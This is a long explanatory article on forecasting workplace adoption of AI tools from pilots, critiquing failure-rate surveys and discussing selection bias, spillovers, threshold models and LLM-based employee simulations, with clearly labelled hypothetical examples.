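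An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks they least want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 95 minutes each and the other four take 40, so the average saving is 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will find a saving of 5%.

Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Having AI also led some to choose different kinds of tasks or do them to a different standard.

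METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect.

An employer has more power than METR to decide which tools people use at work, but banning AI in the comparison group would be unpopular and difficult to enforce. It may also create the wrong comparison, because workers may already use other AI tools. Workers without Copilot in Microsoft's experiment could already use ChatGPT, and the insurer's underwriters may be pasting their letters into a chatbot, with or without permission. The insurer can let the comparison group keep its current tools, record what they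 are, and measure how much the new assistant adds, since that is what the licence fee would pay for.

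## From the pilot to the whole organisation

A pilot shows how some staff responded under the pilot's conditions. The rollout will also reach people who never asked for the tool, in offices that weren't chosen for their enthusiasm, and it will usually give them less help. Results often get worse between pilot and rollout, but it is hard to know by how much, because the best-known figures on failed AI pilots mostly don't measure that decline.

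### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025, news outlets reported that MIT researchers had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed, and shares in several technology companies fell that week. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a preliminary report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. One chart shows how far organisations had got:

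| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

These are percentages of all organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. Of those that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20), as did 80% of those that piloted chatbots (40 ÷ 50). Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, criticises the headline 95% failure rate for counting organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

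Journalists got this wrong, but the report's wording makes the mistake easy. The report makes three different claims, none of which the chart supports. Its summary states that 95% of organisations get no return and, two sentences later, that 5% of pilots extract millions in value. Elsewhere, the 5% is the share of custom tools that reach production.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report never explains where the 95% figure came from. The chart is the likely source, and Goedecke, a software engineer, infers that the chart's numbers are based on some or all of the 52 interviews. If all 52 counted, 5% is two or three organisations. If three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 2% to 16% across all 52, and 11% to 60% among the ten or so that ran a pilot. Even these ranges assume a random sample, which this was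 not.

The report also defines success in two ways. According to a note to the chart, users or executives must have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. According to the appendix, the project must have been deployed beyond the pilot with measurable results, with returns measured six months after the pilot. Wiblin considers this a very high bar, because a project that breaks even, or will only pay off next year, counts as a failure. But under the first definition, one user's remark about productivity might have been enough, so nobody outside the team can tell how high the bar was.

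Six months is short. Large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, according to the report itself, so many of their eventual successes would have counted as failures. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate success rates.

The best defence of the 95% is that it resembles earlier findings. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, cites a 2023 Capgemini figure that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, which is different from producing no profit. He also cites an S&P Global figure that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, but the 42% is a share of companies, not of pilots. Kahn notes that NANDA might gain from the idea that current AI methods don't work, though he sees no sign that this skewed the results. Wiblin is more suspicious, because all four authors work on AI agents,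 which the report recommends as the remedy.

A less famous finding may be more useful to a forecaster. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she still drafted with ChatGPT because she thought it produced better text. The insurer's assistant will also have to compete with chatbots that the underwriters already know.

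### What the larger surveys count

Three larger surveys give less dramatic figures, but they don't measure the same thing either.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | October–November 2024 | Proofs of concept that the average organisation scrapped before production | 46% |
| S&P Global | October–November 2024 | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production | 42% |
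| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | Leaders whose organisation had put at least 40% of its AI experiments into production | 25% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents at organisations using AI who said it was scaling across the enterprise | 44% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI | 37% |

The first two rows come from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which surveyed 1,006 people. A proof of concept is a small project that tests whether an idea can work. The 42% was up from 17% a year earlier, but it describes decisions companies made in or before 2024 about all kinds of AI.

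Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders and found that 25% of organisations had deployed at least 40% of their AI experiments. The News International misreported this as the share of pilots deployed in its headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). Based on Deloitte's figure, the average organisation could have deployed anywhere from 10% to almost 55% of its experiments. The average would be 10% if a quarter of organisations had deployed exactly 40% and the rest none. It would be almost 55% if that quarter had deployed everything and the rest just under 40%.

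The McKinsey figures come from a survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Another 34% of respondents at organisations using AI said they were still piloting it, and 22% that they were experimenting. Many of those pilots may still expand, so it would be wrong to count them as failures.

These percentages cannot be pooled because the same company can rank differently in each. Suppose a company has run ten pilots. Four are in production, three are still running and it has abandoned three. None has affected its productivity or profits. Deloitte would place this company among the most advanced 25%, and S&P Global would not count it among those that abandoned most of their initiatives. Its managers may tell McKinsey that they are scaling AI, but they won't be among the 37% who see a profit, and NANDA would include the company in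 its 95%.

The samples differ too. Deloitte says its respondents' organisations are on AI's leading edge, while McKinsey weighted its answers by each country's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Young rightly warns against treating failure figures from different populations as one statistic, though he too calls the 95% a share of pilots.

### Successful pilots that go no further

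A pilot that is never expanded may have failed, but it may also have succeeded. Deloitte describes how successful pilots stall. A small team can run a pilot in a few months with tidy data, separately from the company's other systems. Full deployment requires security reviews, links to existing software and continuing maintenance, and a project planned for three months can take eighteen. New pilots are cheaper and less risky, so companies keep starting them instead of expanding the ones that worked.

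One of NANDA's interviews illustrates this, though Deloitte doesn't count how often it happens. A vice-president of procurement at a drug company asked how to justify a tool that makes a team faster but doesn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs. Such a tool might lose its budget even if staff liked it and used it every day.

Suppose companies run 100 pilots. In 60 of them, staff use the tool and their work improves, but management extends only 25 of those 60 and none of the rest. Of the 75 pilots that never reach production, 35 worked, but someone who sees only the production rate in a survey may conclude that employees rejected three tools in four. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company may roll out a tool whose pilot went badly, and anyone judging by production rates will count it as a success.

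A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether the rollout will happen and how staff will respond if it does. The surveys above are mostly evidence about whether it will happen. A forecaster who predicts that 40% of underwriters will use the assistant by June should also specify that the forecast is void if the insurer cancels the rollout, because a cancellation would not show how the underwriters would have responded.

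### Volunteers

Volunteer selection distorts a pilot's results when the people who choose to join differ from those who don't. The problem showed up clearly in a workplace wellness programme that Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif offered to randomly chosen employees of an American university (*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, 2019). Employees who took part had lower medical spending and healthier habits the year before the programme than those who didn't. Simply comparing the two groups would have made the programme look effective, but the randomised comparison found no significant effect on medical spending or productivity after more than two years.

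People who are keen on AI differ from their colleagues too. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell report that open, innovative and proactive employees have more positive attitudes to AI tools, and that younger and less experienced workers take them up more readily. They cite a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that each extra year of age went with a 0.7-percentage-point lower likelihood of using generative AI. If an employer's volunteers are on average ten years younger than its other staff, age would account for about 7 percentage points of any difference in use. Personality and interest are harder to find in personnel records, so adjusting for age and grade will usually remove only part of the distortion.

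The effect may sometimes be small. Leaders surveyed by Deloitte reported that the share of workers with access to approved AI tools grew by half in a year, from under 40% to just under 60%. Among workers with access, the share who used AI daily hardly changed, staying below 60%. It should have fallen if the newcomers were much less willing than the first users. Better tools could have made up for weaker interest, though, and leaders may not know how often their staff use AI. Even so, an employer should measure the difference instead of assuming it is large. It can do this only if the pilot includes people who didn't volunteer, as the UK trade department's did.

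### Favourable first sites

Organisations also choose where to run a pilot, and they rarely choose the office where it is most likely to fail. Hunt Allcott measured the effect of this kind of choice in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015). The American company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and utilities tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

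The ten experiments were sound, but the utilities that adopted the programme early tended to serve more environmentally minded areas, where customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy and so had more to save. Allcott's prediction took account of many household characteristics, but data from ten early sites were not enough to show how the programme would work in places unlike any of them.

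Employers may differ at least as much as utilities do. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* reports that about 73% of staff at leading companies were using generative AI tools after six months, compared with 36% at median ones. BCG advises companies on such projects, and it may have classed companies as "leading" partly because their usage was high. Offices within one company could differ too. If the head of the Leeds office asked to go first, her underwriters may have a manager who shows them how to use the assistant, while underwriters elsewhere may have one who doesn't tell them about it.

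Choosing two sites at random is better than choosing one good one, but results from two offices are still weak evidence about fifty. An employer that can run the pilot at only two sites should probably include one where it expects trouble. If the assistant does well there, the employer can be more confident in its forecast for the other offices, and if it does badly, the employer will have learned this before deploying it everywhere.

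### Support that thins out

The economist John List calls the loss of an effect at scale a "voltage drop". In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), he asks whether a restaurant's success depends on its chef or its ingredients, since a chain can buy more ingredients but cannot duplicate the chef. An AI pilot's success may similarly depend on a project manager who sits beside people and fixes their prompts, which one person cannot do for a whole organisation.

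Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, describe a trial of a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract. Some schools, chosen at random, got the teacher through a charity and others through the government. Pupils' test scores rose under the charity but not under the government. The programme was the same on paper, but the result depended on who ran it, so a forecast based on the charity's results would have been wrong for the government's schools.

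Staff pilots often have help that an employer can't provide for everyone. In the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial, 42 of the 218 participants, about one in five, volunteered to help their colleagues. An employer with 2,000 staff would need 385 volunteers to match that. Paid support per person falls even faster if the budget stays the same. For example, if one coach spends 20 hours a week helping the 30 underwriters in a pilot, each gets 40 minutes, but that drops to four minutes when the same coach has to help all 300 underwriters.

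In Humlum and Vestergaard's later surveys of Danish workers, 83% of those whose employers encouraged them to use AI chatbots had used them, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. Employers may encourage AI mainly where staff already like it, so use might not fall by 36 percentage points if the encouragement stopped. The gap is still a reason to give the pilot group the same support that the budget will cover in the full rollout.

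### Effects on colleagues

A spillover is an effect of one person's use of a tool on colleagues who may not have it. Spillovers can make a pilot look better or worse than the rollout will be. Suppose half of a team gets an AI assistant and writes 10% more letters. The other half has to correct mistakes in those letters, so its own output falls by 4%. Comparing the two halves will show a 14-point advantage for the assistant, although the team as a whole produces only 3% more.

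Bruno Crépon and colleagues found such an effect in a job-placement programme for young French graduates, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers in each area who were offered help. Those offered help found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of jobseekers in the same areas who were not offered it. In an ordinary trial, those losses would have made the programme look more successful than it was.

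An employer could copy the design by giving the assistant to no one in some teams, half of the staff in others and everyone in the rest. If people without the assistant do worse in the mixed teams than in the teams where no one has it, their colleagues' use of it is harming them. If they do better, they may be learning from colleagues or receiving clearer letters.

Peer influence can also raise use as a tool spreads. At Microsoft, engineers were more likely to try a coding agent when more of their close colleagues used one, so a pilot with a few users in each team could underestimate use once everyone has access. Who those colleagues are also matters. According to Challapally and colleagues, many of the strongest deployments began with "power users" who had already experimented with AI on their own. If the insurer recruits all its power users for the pilot, they will influence one another,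 and the remaining offices will have fewer enthusiasts to learn from.

### Bottlenecks further along

Faster work by one group helps an organisation only if the next group can handle the extra output. Suppose the insurer's 300 underwriters write 20 letters each a week, 6,000 in total, and a compliance team can check up to 6,300. In a pilot, 30 underwriters use the assistant and write 20% more. That adds 120 letters, all of which the compliance team can check. When all 300 underwriters do the same, they add 1,200 letters, but the team can check only 300 of them. Completed letters rise by 5%, and the other 900 wait in a queue. The pilot measured the underwriters' gain correctly but could not have revealed the limit, because it used only 120 of the team's 300 spare checks.

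Software teams seem to have run into this problem. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes and that their reviews took 91% longer. This is what one would expect if code became easier to write but people still had to check it, though the comparison does not prove that AI caused either change.

McKinsey's results fit the same explanation. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents saw any effect on operating profit. People may overrate their own gains, and costs such as licences may absorb real gains. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of their "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. There were only 92 high performers,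 and McKinsey picked them by their reported profits, so redesign might be a result of success as well as a cause.

Bottlenecks can also change how employees respond. An underwriter who sees her extra letters waiting in a queue has little reason to keep writing faster. An employer can check for bottlenecks before the rollout by asking every team that receives the underwriters' work how much more it could handle.

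### Incentives after the pilot

Participants in a pilot usually risk little by trying the tool or giving up on it. In a rollout, managers may require people to use it. Leaders in Deloitte's survey described 13% of non-technical workers as highly enthusiastic about AI and 55% as open to it. They thought that another 21% would rather not use AI but would if required, and that 4% actively distrusted and avoided it. If these leaders' impressions are right, a mandate could bring in about a fifth of non-technical workers, whom a voluntary pilot would miss, though some of them may game a usage target.

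Staff may also change their minds about a tool if they think it threatens their jobs. McKinsey found that 39% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their employer's headcount over the next year, up from 32% in 2025. The 2025 expectations were too high, since only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. But staff respond to what they expect, and a company that announces cuts halfway through a rollout changes the conditions its pilot tested.

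The evidence on how much these fears matter is mixed. Challapally and colleagues heard far fewer worries about jobs than they expected, and most users welcomed the automation of tedious work. However, their interviewees had agreed to talk about AI, and the executives among them were reluctant to disclose how many jobs AI had already eliminated.

In S&P Global's survey, 28% of respondents named staff resistance as a concern. Respondents who reported an above-average rate of project failure were 36% more likely to name it than respondents overall, which works out to about 38% of them. S&P Global takes this as a sign that companies explain AI badly or use it in the wrong places. Staff could equally be resisting because they have watched several AI projects fail.

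### How much effects shrink

*RCTs to Scale*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), is one of the largest comparisons between small trials and large ones. It covers nudges, which are small changes such as rewording a letter or sending a reminder. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two organisations that run nudges for American government bodies, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

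The nudges run at scale had about a sixth of the effect reported in published trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to publish trials with striking results, and small trials are more likely to produce them by luck. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest of the gap. An employer therefore shouldn't divide its pilot's result by six to predict the effect across the whole organisation.

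Employers select results in a similar way. Suppose a company pilots ten tools with 100 people each, and 40% of staff would use each one. Luck will make the ten results differ, and the best will show about 47.5% on average. If the company rolls out that tool, use will probably fall by more than 7 points even if the tool, the people and the support stay the same. The company could remove this error by repeating the winning pilot with new staff before the rollout. It could also base the forecast on all ten results, though that would be too pessimistic if one tool really was better.

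*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) examines the effects of AI chatbots across a whole economy. It links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, from late 2023 and late 2024, to official records of pay and hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, whereas Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents solve about 15% more problems per hour. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

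Site selection may explain part of the difference between 3% and 15%, because researchers have tended to study AI in jobs that suit it. Danish workers also chose when to use a chatbot, often without training. But the two figures measure different things, and the Danish time savings are workers' own estimates. Output may have risen even though earnings were stable, since employers may be slow to share gains with staff. The surveys also predate today's agents, which can do much longer tasks. For an employer, the surveys are best read as a warning that many people can use a tool for two years without much change in the outcomes recorded in payroll data.

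### Correcting a pilot for its volunteers

Volunteer selection is the easiest of these problems to correct. Suppose the insurer invites all 2,000 of its office staff to join a pilot of the assistant, and 300 of them (15%) volunteer. It gives the assistant to 70 volunteers and to 30 people drawn at random from the staff who didn't volunteer. By the last month, the logs show who is still active:

| Group | Share of the pilot | Share of all staff | Active in the last month |
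|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 70% | 15% | 60% |
| Non-volunteers | 30% | 85% | 30% |

The pilot's overall result weights each group by its share of the pilot:

*0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% = 51%*

A forecast for the rollout should weight each group by its share of all staff instead:

*0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 30% = 34.5%*

This is called reweighting. It lowers the forecast from 1,020 active users to 690, which could save the insurer several hundred licences.

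The forecast doesn't depend much on the share of staff who volunteer. If 25% had volunteered instead of 15%, it would have risen from 34.5% to 37.5%. It depends far more on the 30% figure for non-volunteers, which comes from only nine active people out of thirty. Counting sampling error alone, the forecast's 95% margin is about 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 49%. Giving the same 100 licences to 16 volunteers and 84 non-volunteers would have reduced the margin to about 9 points. Filling a pilot with volunteers therefore wastes places, because volunteers are a small share of staff and their results have little effect on the forecast.

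If a pilot includes only volunteers, reweighting is impossible. The insurer would know only that volunteers make up 15% of staff and that 60% of them are active. Total use could be anywhere from 9% of staff, if nobody else uses the assistant, to 94%, if everyone else does. To narrow that range, the insurer would have to take a figure for non-volunteers from another rollout or guess one.

Reweighting adjusts for the mix of people in the pilot but not for the conditions they worked in. The 30% figure describes non-volunteers who had a coach, worked in offices the insurer chose and sat near enthusiastic colleagues. If use among non-volunteers falls to 20% once the coach has 2,000 people to help, the forecast drops to 26%. If it rises to 40% because everybody's colleagues now use the assistant, the forecast becomes 43%. The pilot can't show which is more likely, because it included neither situation.

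Reweighting the results of a voluntary pilot cannot show how people will respond to incentives that were absent from the pilot, such as a weekly target or an announcement of job cuts. It also cannot reveal bottlenecks such as a queue that forms only when everyone works faster. Reweighting can correct for unusual sites only if the pilot included some ordinary ones.

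## Building a simulated workforce

A pilot can't show how staff would respond to a rollout plan it didn't test, or what happens once everyone has the tool. An employer can explore both questions with a computer model that represents each employee and works out what they would do under a given rollout. The simplest models give each person one rule about when to start using a tool, while the newest use a language model to imitate each employee.

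### Thresholds

Some people wait to see what their colleagues do before they try anything new. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) described this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 starts alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of innovations too.

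Suppose two teams of ten underwriters get the insurer's drafting assistant:

| | Thresholds | Users in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0, 1, 2, 3, **4**, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Team B | 0, 1, 2, 3, **5**, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |

In Team A, the person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten use the assistant. In Team B, four people start, and adoption stops there because everyone else is waiting for at least five users. The average threshold is 4.5 in Team A and 4.6 in Team B, so a survey of average willingness would show almost no difference between them.

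The calculation repeats one step until the number stops changing:

*users next week = people whose threshold is no higher than the number of users this week*

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for a tool to reach everyone. For every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. Team B fails this condition at L = 4, because only four people have a threshold of 4 or lower. If a coach spends an hour with one of the two people with a threshold of 5 and lowers it to 4, the whole team will end up using the assistant. Spending that hour with the person with a threshold of 9 instead would not add any users.

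Larger groups can be just as sensitive. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds from a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people joined in when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly all of them did when it was slightly higher. He also imagined drawing groups of 100 at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds. More than half of those groups would have one participant or none, because by chance they lacked somebody with a very low threshold. Two offices could therefore respond very differently to the same rollout without any difference in their managers or training.

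These abrupt changes depend partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each person a probability of acting:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m × (T − L)))*

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of use, both as percentages of the group, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. Suppose one person in a group of 100 has started and the next-lowest threshold is 2. Under Granovetter's rule, the spread stops there. With m at 0.2, anyone with a threshold of 2 still has a 45% chance of starting at the next step. A little randomness in individuals made the group's behaviour more predictable, because a single gap between thresholds no longer decided the outcome. The benefit is smaller in small groups. In Team B, one person is 10% of the team, so each of the two people with a threshold of 5 has only a 12% chance of starting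 early under the same formula.

To forecast with a threshold model, an employer has to know everyone's threshold, who pays attention to whom, and how much weight each relationship carries. In Granovetter's example of why relationships matter, a person will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. Only 48 have, so she stays out. But if she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts each friend twice, her count is 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins.

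Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order in which people adopted something elsewhere, then finding which characteristics predict a low threshold. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated how personal characteristics related to thresholds in 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, although nobody could have measured some of the characteristics in advance.

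The insurer could copy Dozier's method with the logs from its claims office, but it would probably fall short of that halfway mark. In the studies of workplace AI described earlier, job characteristics and perceived threats explained at most 4% of the variation in how long or how often people used it. Granovetter also warns that a person's threshold depends on the situation, so a claims handler who waited for three colleagues to try one tool first may try the next without waiting for anyone.

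Colleagues' use may also be hard to see. If half a team drafts letters with the assistant but nobody mentions it, people who would have started using it once half their colleagues did will keep waiting. A threshold model is therefore more useful for finding out what could stop a rollout than for predicting what percentage of employees will end up using the tool. The model also treats use as a yes-or-no decision, so it cannot represent depth of use, gaming or a loss of trust.

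### Replacing the rules with a language model

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rule-based models with replicas built on language models. Rules make results easy to interpret, but they limit the situations a model can handle and oversimplify people. A language model can respond to a situation that no rule covers, such as an email announcing that managers will see the usage logs.

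The Stanford team built replicas of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours about their life and their views on current issues. Whenever the researchers asked a replica a question, they gave the language model the full interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. Interviewing the insurer's 300 underwriters this way would take 600 hours of their working time.

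Vaid and Whillans propose a design for workplaces that relies on questionnaires and existing records instead of long interviews. They call the result "dynamic employee agents", because the simulated employees are supposed to change from one workday to the next. The inputs come from three places:

- Personnel records supply each person's role, team and manager.
- Psychological questionnaires measure traits and attitudes such as engagement, trust in the team, psychological safety and creativity. Others cover the organisation's culture and each team's norms.
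- Workplace software such as Microsoft Teams supplies digital activity, for example how someone's calendar looked on a given day.

The employer builds each simulated employee in two layers. A prompt describing the person's role and background makes the language model draw on what it has learned about similar people. The person's own questionnaire scores then narrow the prediction. Two senior underwriters of the same age would otherwise be simulated identically, but with the scores included, their predicted reactions can differ if one trusts her team and the other does not.

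The simulation then proceeds one workday at a time. Vaid and Whillans offer two ways to fill a day with events. In the observed version, the prompt includes real data, so if the calendar shows a morning of back-to-back meetings, the simulated employee has them too. In the synthesised version, a language model invents the meetings, changes in workload and conversations. The employer can also group simulated employees into teams, so that they interact with teammates more often than with others.

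A rollout enters as a change in those events. Their article contains no prompts or code, so here is an invented example of what the model might receive for one underwriter on one day:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Role and background | Senior underwriter, 14 years' service, team of ten |
| Questionnaire scores | Engagement 3.2 out of 5, trust in team 4.1, psychological safety 2.4 |
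| Events of the day | Meetings until noon, eight renewal letters due, a colleague complains about an error in a draft |
| Rollout | The assistant is available, and her manager expects twenty prompts a week and can see the logs |

In the model's output, she might start two letters with the assistant, send three needless prompts to reach the target and end the day slightly less engaged. The next day's prompt would include that history. The insurer would test voluntary use by changing only the last row and running the same weeks again.

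Both ways of filling the day have a weakness. A forecast for next spring that uses observed data has to replay days from before the assistant changed anyone's work. If a language model generates the days instead, it supplies both the workplace and the employee's reaction to it, so a mistaken idea of insurance work will affect both.

Small errors could also grow once simulated employees influence one another. If a forecaster adds up 300 independent predictions, some of the errors may cancel. But if the simulated fifth underwriter in Team B is slightly too reluctant to use the tool, that error can spread to the rest of the team.

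### How much the prompt decides

*Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?* shows how strongly the prompt's description of a decision-maker can affect the result. Qi, Guo and Qi (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate manufacturing firms, not employees. In each of five rounds, the firms decided whether to buy a camera system for inspecting products, as the system became cheaper and more accurate. When the prompt described a rational optimiser, all the firms had adopted the system by the fourth round. When it described a sceptical family-business owner who preferred proven technology, none did. With a cautious, practical manager, half had adopted it by the end.

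Qi and colleagues interpret the three descriptions as different types of people, which is reasonable if an employer knows how many of each type it has. But a forecaster who writes "experienced and cautious" instead of "experienced and practical" in the role prompt may unknowingly determine the model's answer. Questionnaire scores should help because they come from employees, though someone still has to decide how to describe a trust score of 2.1 to the model.

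The prompt can also supply the reasons that simulated people give. The simulated managers most often cited disruption to production during installation. Qi and colleagues present this anxiety as behaviour that standard theory would not predict, but every firm's prompt included the production loss to expect. The colleague's complaint in the underwriter's example could have the same effect. The insurer should write its prompts before it sees any results, run each plan with several wordings, and distrust any ranking of plans that changes with the wording.

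### Comparing rollouts

Managers can test every plan in parallel on a simulated workforce. Because language models give varying answers, each plan is run several times. Testing three plans on 300 underwriters over 120 workdays, with 20 runs per plan, means simulating about 2.2 million workdays. The simulation produces a daily record of each simulated employee's behaviour, such as tool use and collaboration, and states, such as engagement and trust. Managers can also survey the simulated staff or interview them about their reasons.

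Suppose the insurer gets these results for the last month:

| Plan | Regular users (range over 20 runs) | Letters begun with the assistant | Users who only game the target, as a share of staff | Change in trust, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no training | 33% (29–37%) | 15% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Voluntary, paid training | 41% (37–45%) | 22% | 0% | +0.1 |
| Weekly target | 58% (53–63%) | 14% | 21% | −0.4 |

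The weekly target produces the most regular users only when the count includes people gaming it. Without them, the share of regular users is 37%, lower than with paid training, and the target also reduces trust somewhat. The insurer could reasonably drop the target and pilot the training plan.

The ranges in the table understate the real uncertainty because they show only how much the model's answers vary between runs. More runs would make the averages more precise, but they wouldn't correct the error if the simulated underwriters are keener on new technology than real ones.

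Unlike a real person, each simulated employee can go through every plan from the same starting point, so the insurer could list the underwriters whom a target would turn into users and those whom it would put off. Even with a good model, though, people can be on these lists by chance. Suppose every simulated underwriter has a 40% chance of becoming a regular user under either plan, so the choice of plan makes no difference. If the insurer compares one run of each, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of them, or 72 people, will be users only under the second plan, and another 72 only under the first. The choice of plan would appear to have changed the behaviour of almost half the department. Running the same plan twice shows how much of this difference is noise, and averaging each person's result over many runs removes most of the noise.

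Vaid and Whillans describe simulation as a stage before the pilot that makes the pilot less likely to fail, and they leave the final judgement to real employees. They support the idea with NANDA's weak 95% failure figure, but sample size is a better argument for it. A department of 300 is too small to test three plans against one another, so a cheap way to discard the worst plan would be valuable even if it were only moderately reliable.

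The pilot can test the simulation. If the insurer gives the assistant and paid training to 150 randomly chosen underwriters, the margin of error on the share of regular users will be about 8 points. A real result of 25% would show that the simulated 41% was badly wrong. The same pilot could not confirm that training adds 8 points to voluntary use, because detecting that difference would take about 570 people in each group.

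Vaid and Whillans write that they have developed and empirically validated such a platform. Their article reports no results from the platform and names no employer that has used it, so the article is evidence that a design exists, but not that companies rely on it. Stanford's replicas imitated members of the public for research.

### Consent and the people who refuse

A simulated employee contains a real person's job history and attitudes, and possibly a record of their working days. Vaid and Whillans argue that the employer must get each person's consent at the start and ask again whenever it wants to use the simulation for a substantially new question. It should also renew consent periodically, because a model built on three-year-old answers may no longer resemble the person who gave them.

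The article also recommends that the software itself block the use of simulation results in performance reviews and disciplinary decisions, rather than leaving this to a written policy. Otherwise, a manager could ask which of the simulated underwriters would resign if the insurer froze pay, then pass over their real counterparts for promotion because of something they never said or did. The article also proposes logging every query, banning by contract any merging of the data with other records, and letting outsiders audit the system.

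Vaid and Whillans think that testing policies on replicas of real employees is somewhere between modelling and experimenting on the employees themselves, and that employers should treat it as closer to an experiment. That seems right when the results affect those employees. For example, an employer may give an underwriter a weekly target because the underwriter's replica tolerated one.

Asking for consent can also make the sample less representative. Vaid and Whillans expect the people who agree to be more open to new experiences, more trusting of management or more secure in their jobs, all of which could affect how they respond to an AI tool. If 180 of the 300 underwriters consent, and the simulation correctly predicts that half of them will become regular users, the share of regular users in the whole department could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 120.

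The insurer could model the 120 employees who refused as a group, using both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and report the range of results. This would be more honest than simulating each of them from role and background alone. Those simulations would lack the trust scores that probably explain why people refused, and imitating a named person who has said no would defeat the purpose of asking. Vaid and Whillans would require developers to disclose whom their simulation does not represent.

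They also propose showing staff the predicted psychological effects of a restructuring before it begins, broken down by role and team structure. They compare this with the information patients receive before joining a clinical trial. But in a team of three, an average may reveal what the model predicts for one person. Employees who read that a weekly target will probably lower their trust may also respond differently than if they had never seen the forecast, which makes its accuracy harder to judge afterwards. Neither problem is a good reason for secrecy, but the insurer should combine results for small teams before publishing and keep a dated copy of the original forecast.

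### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the data that an employer can use. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including inferring people's emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

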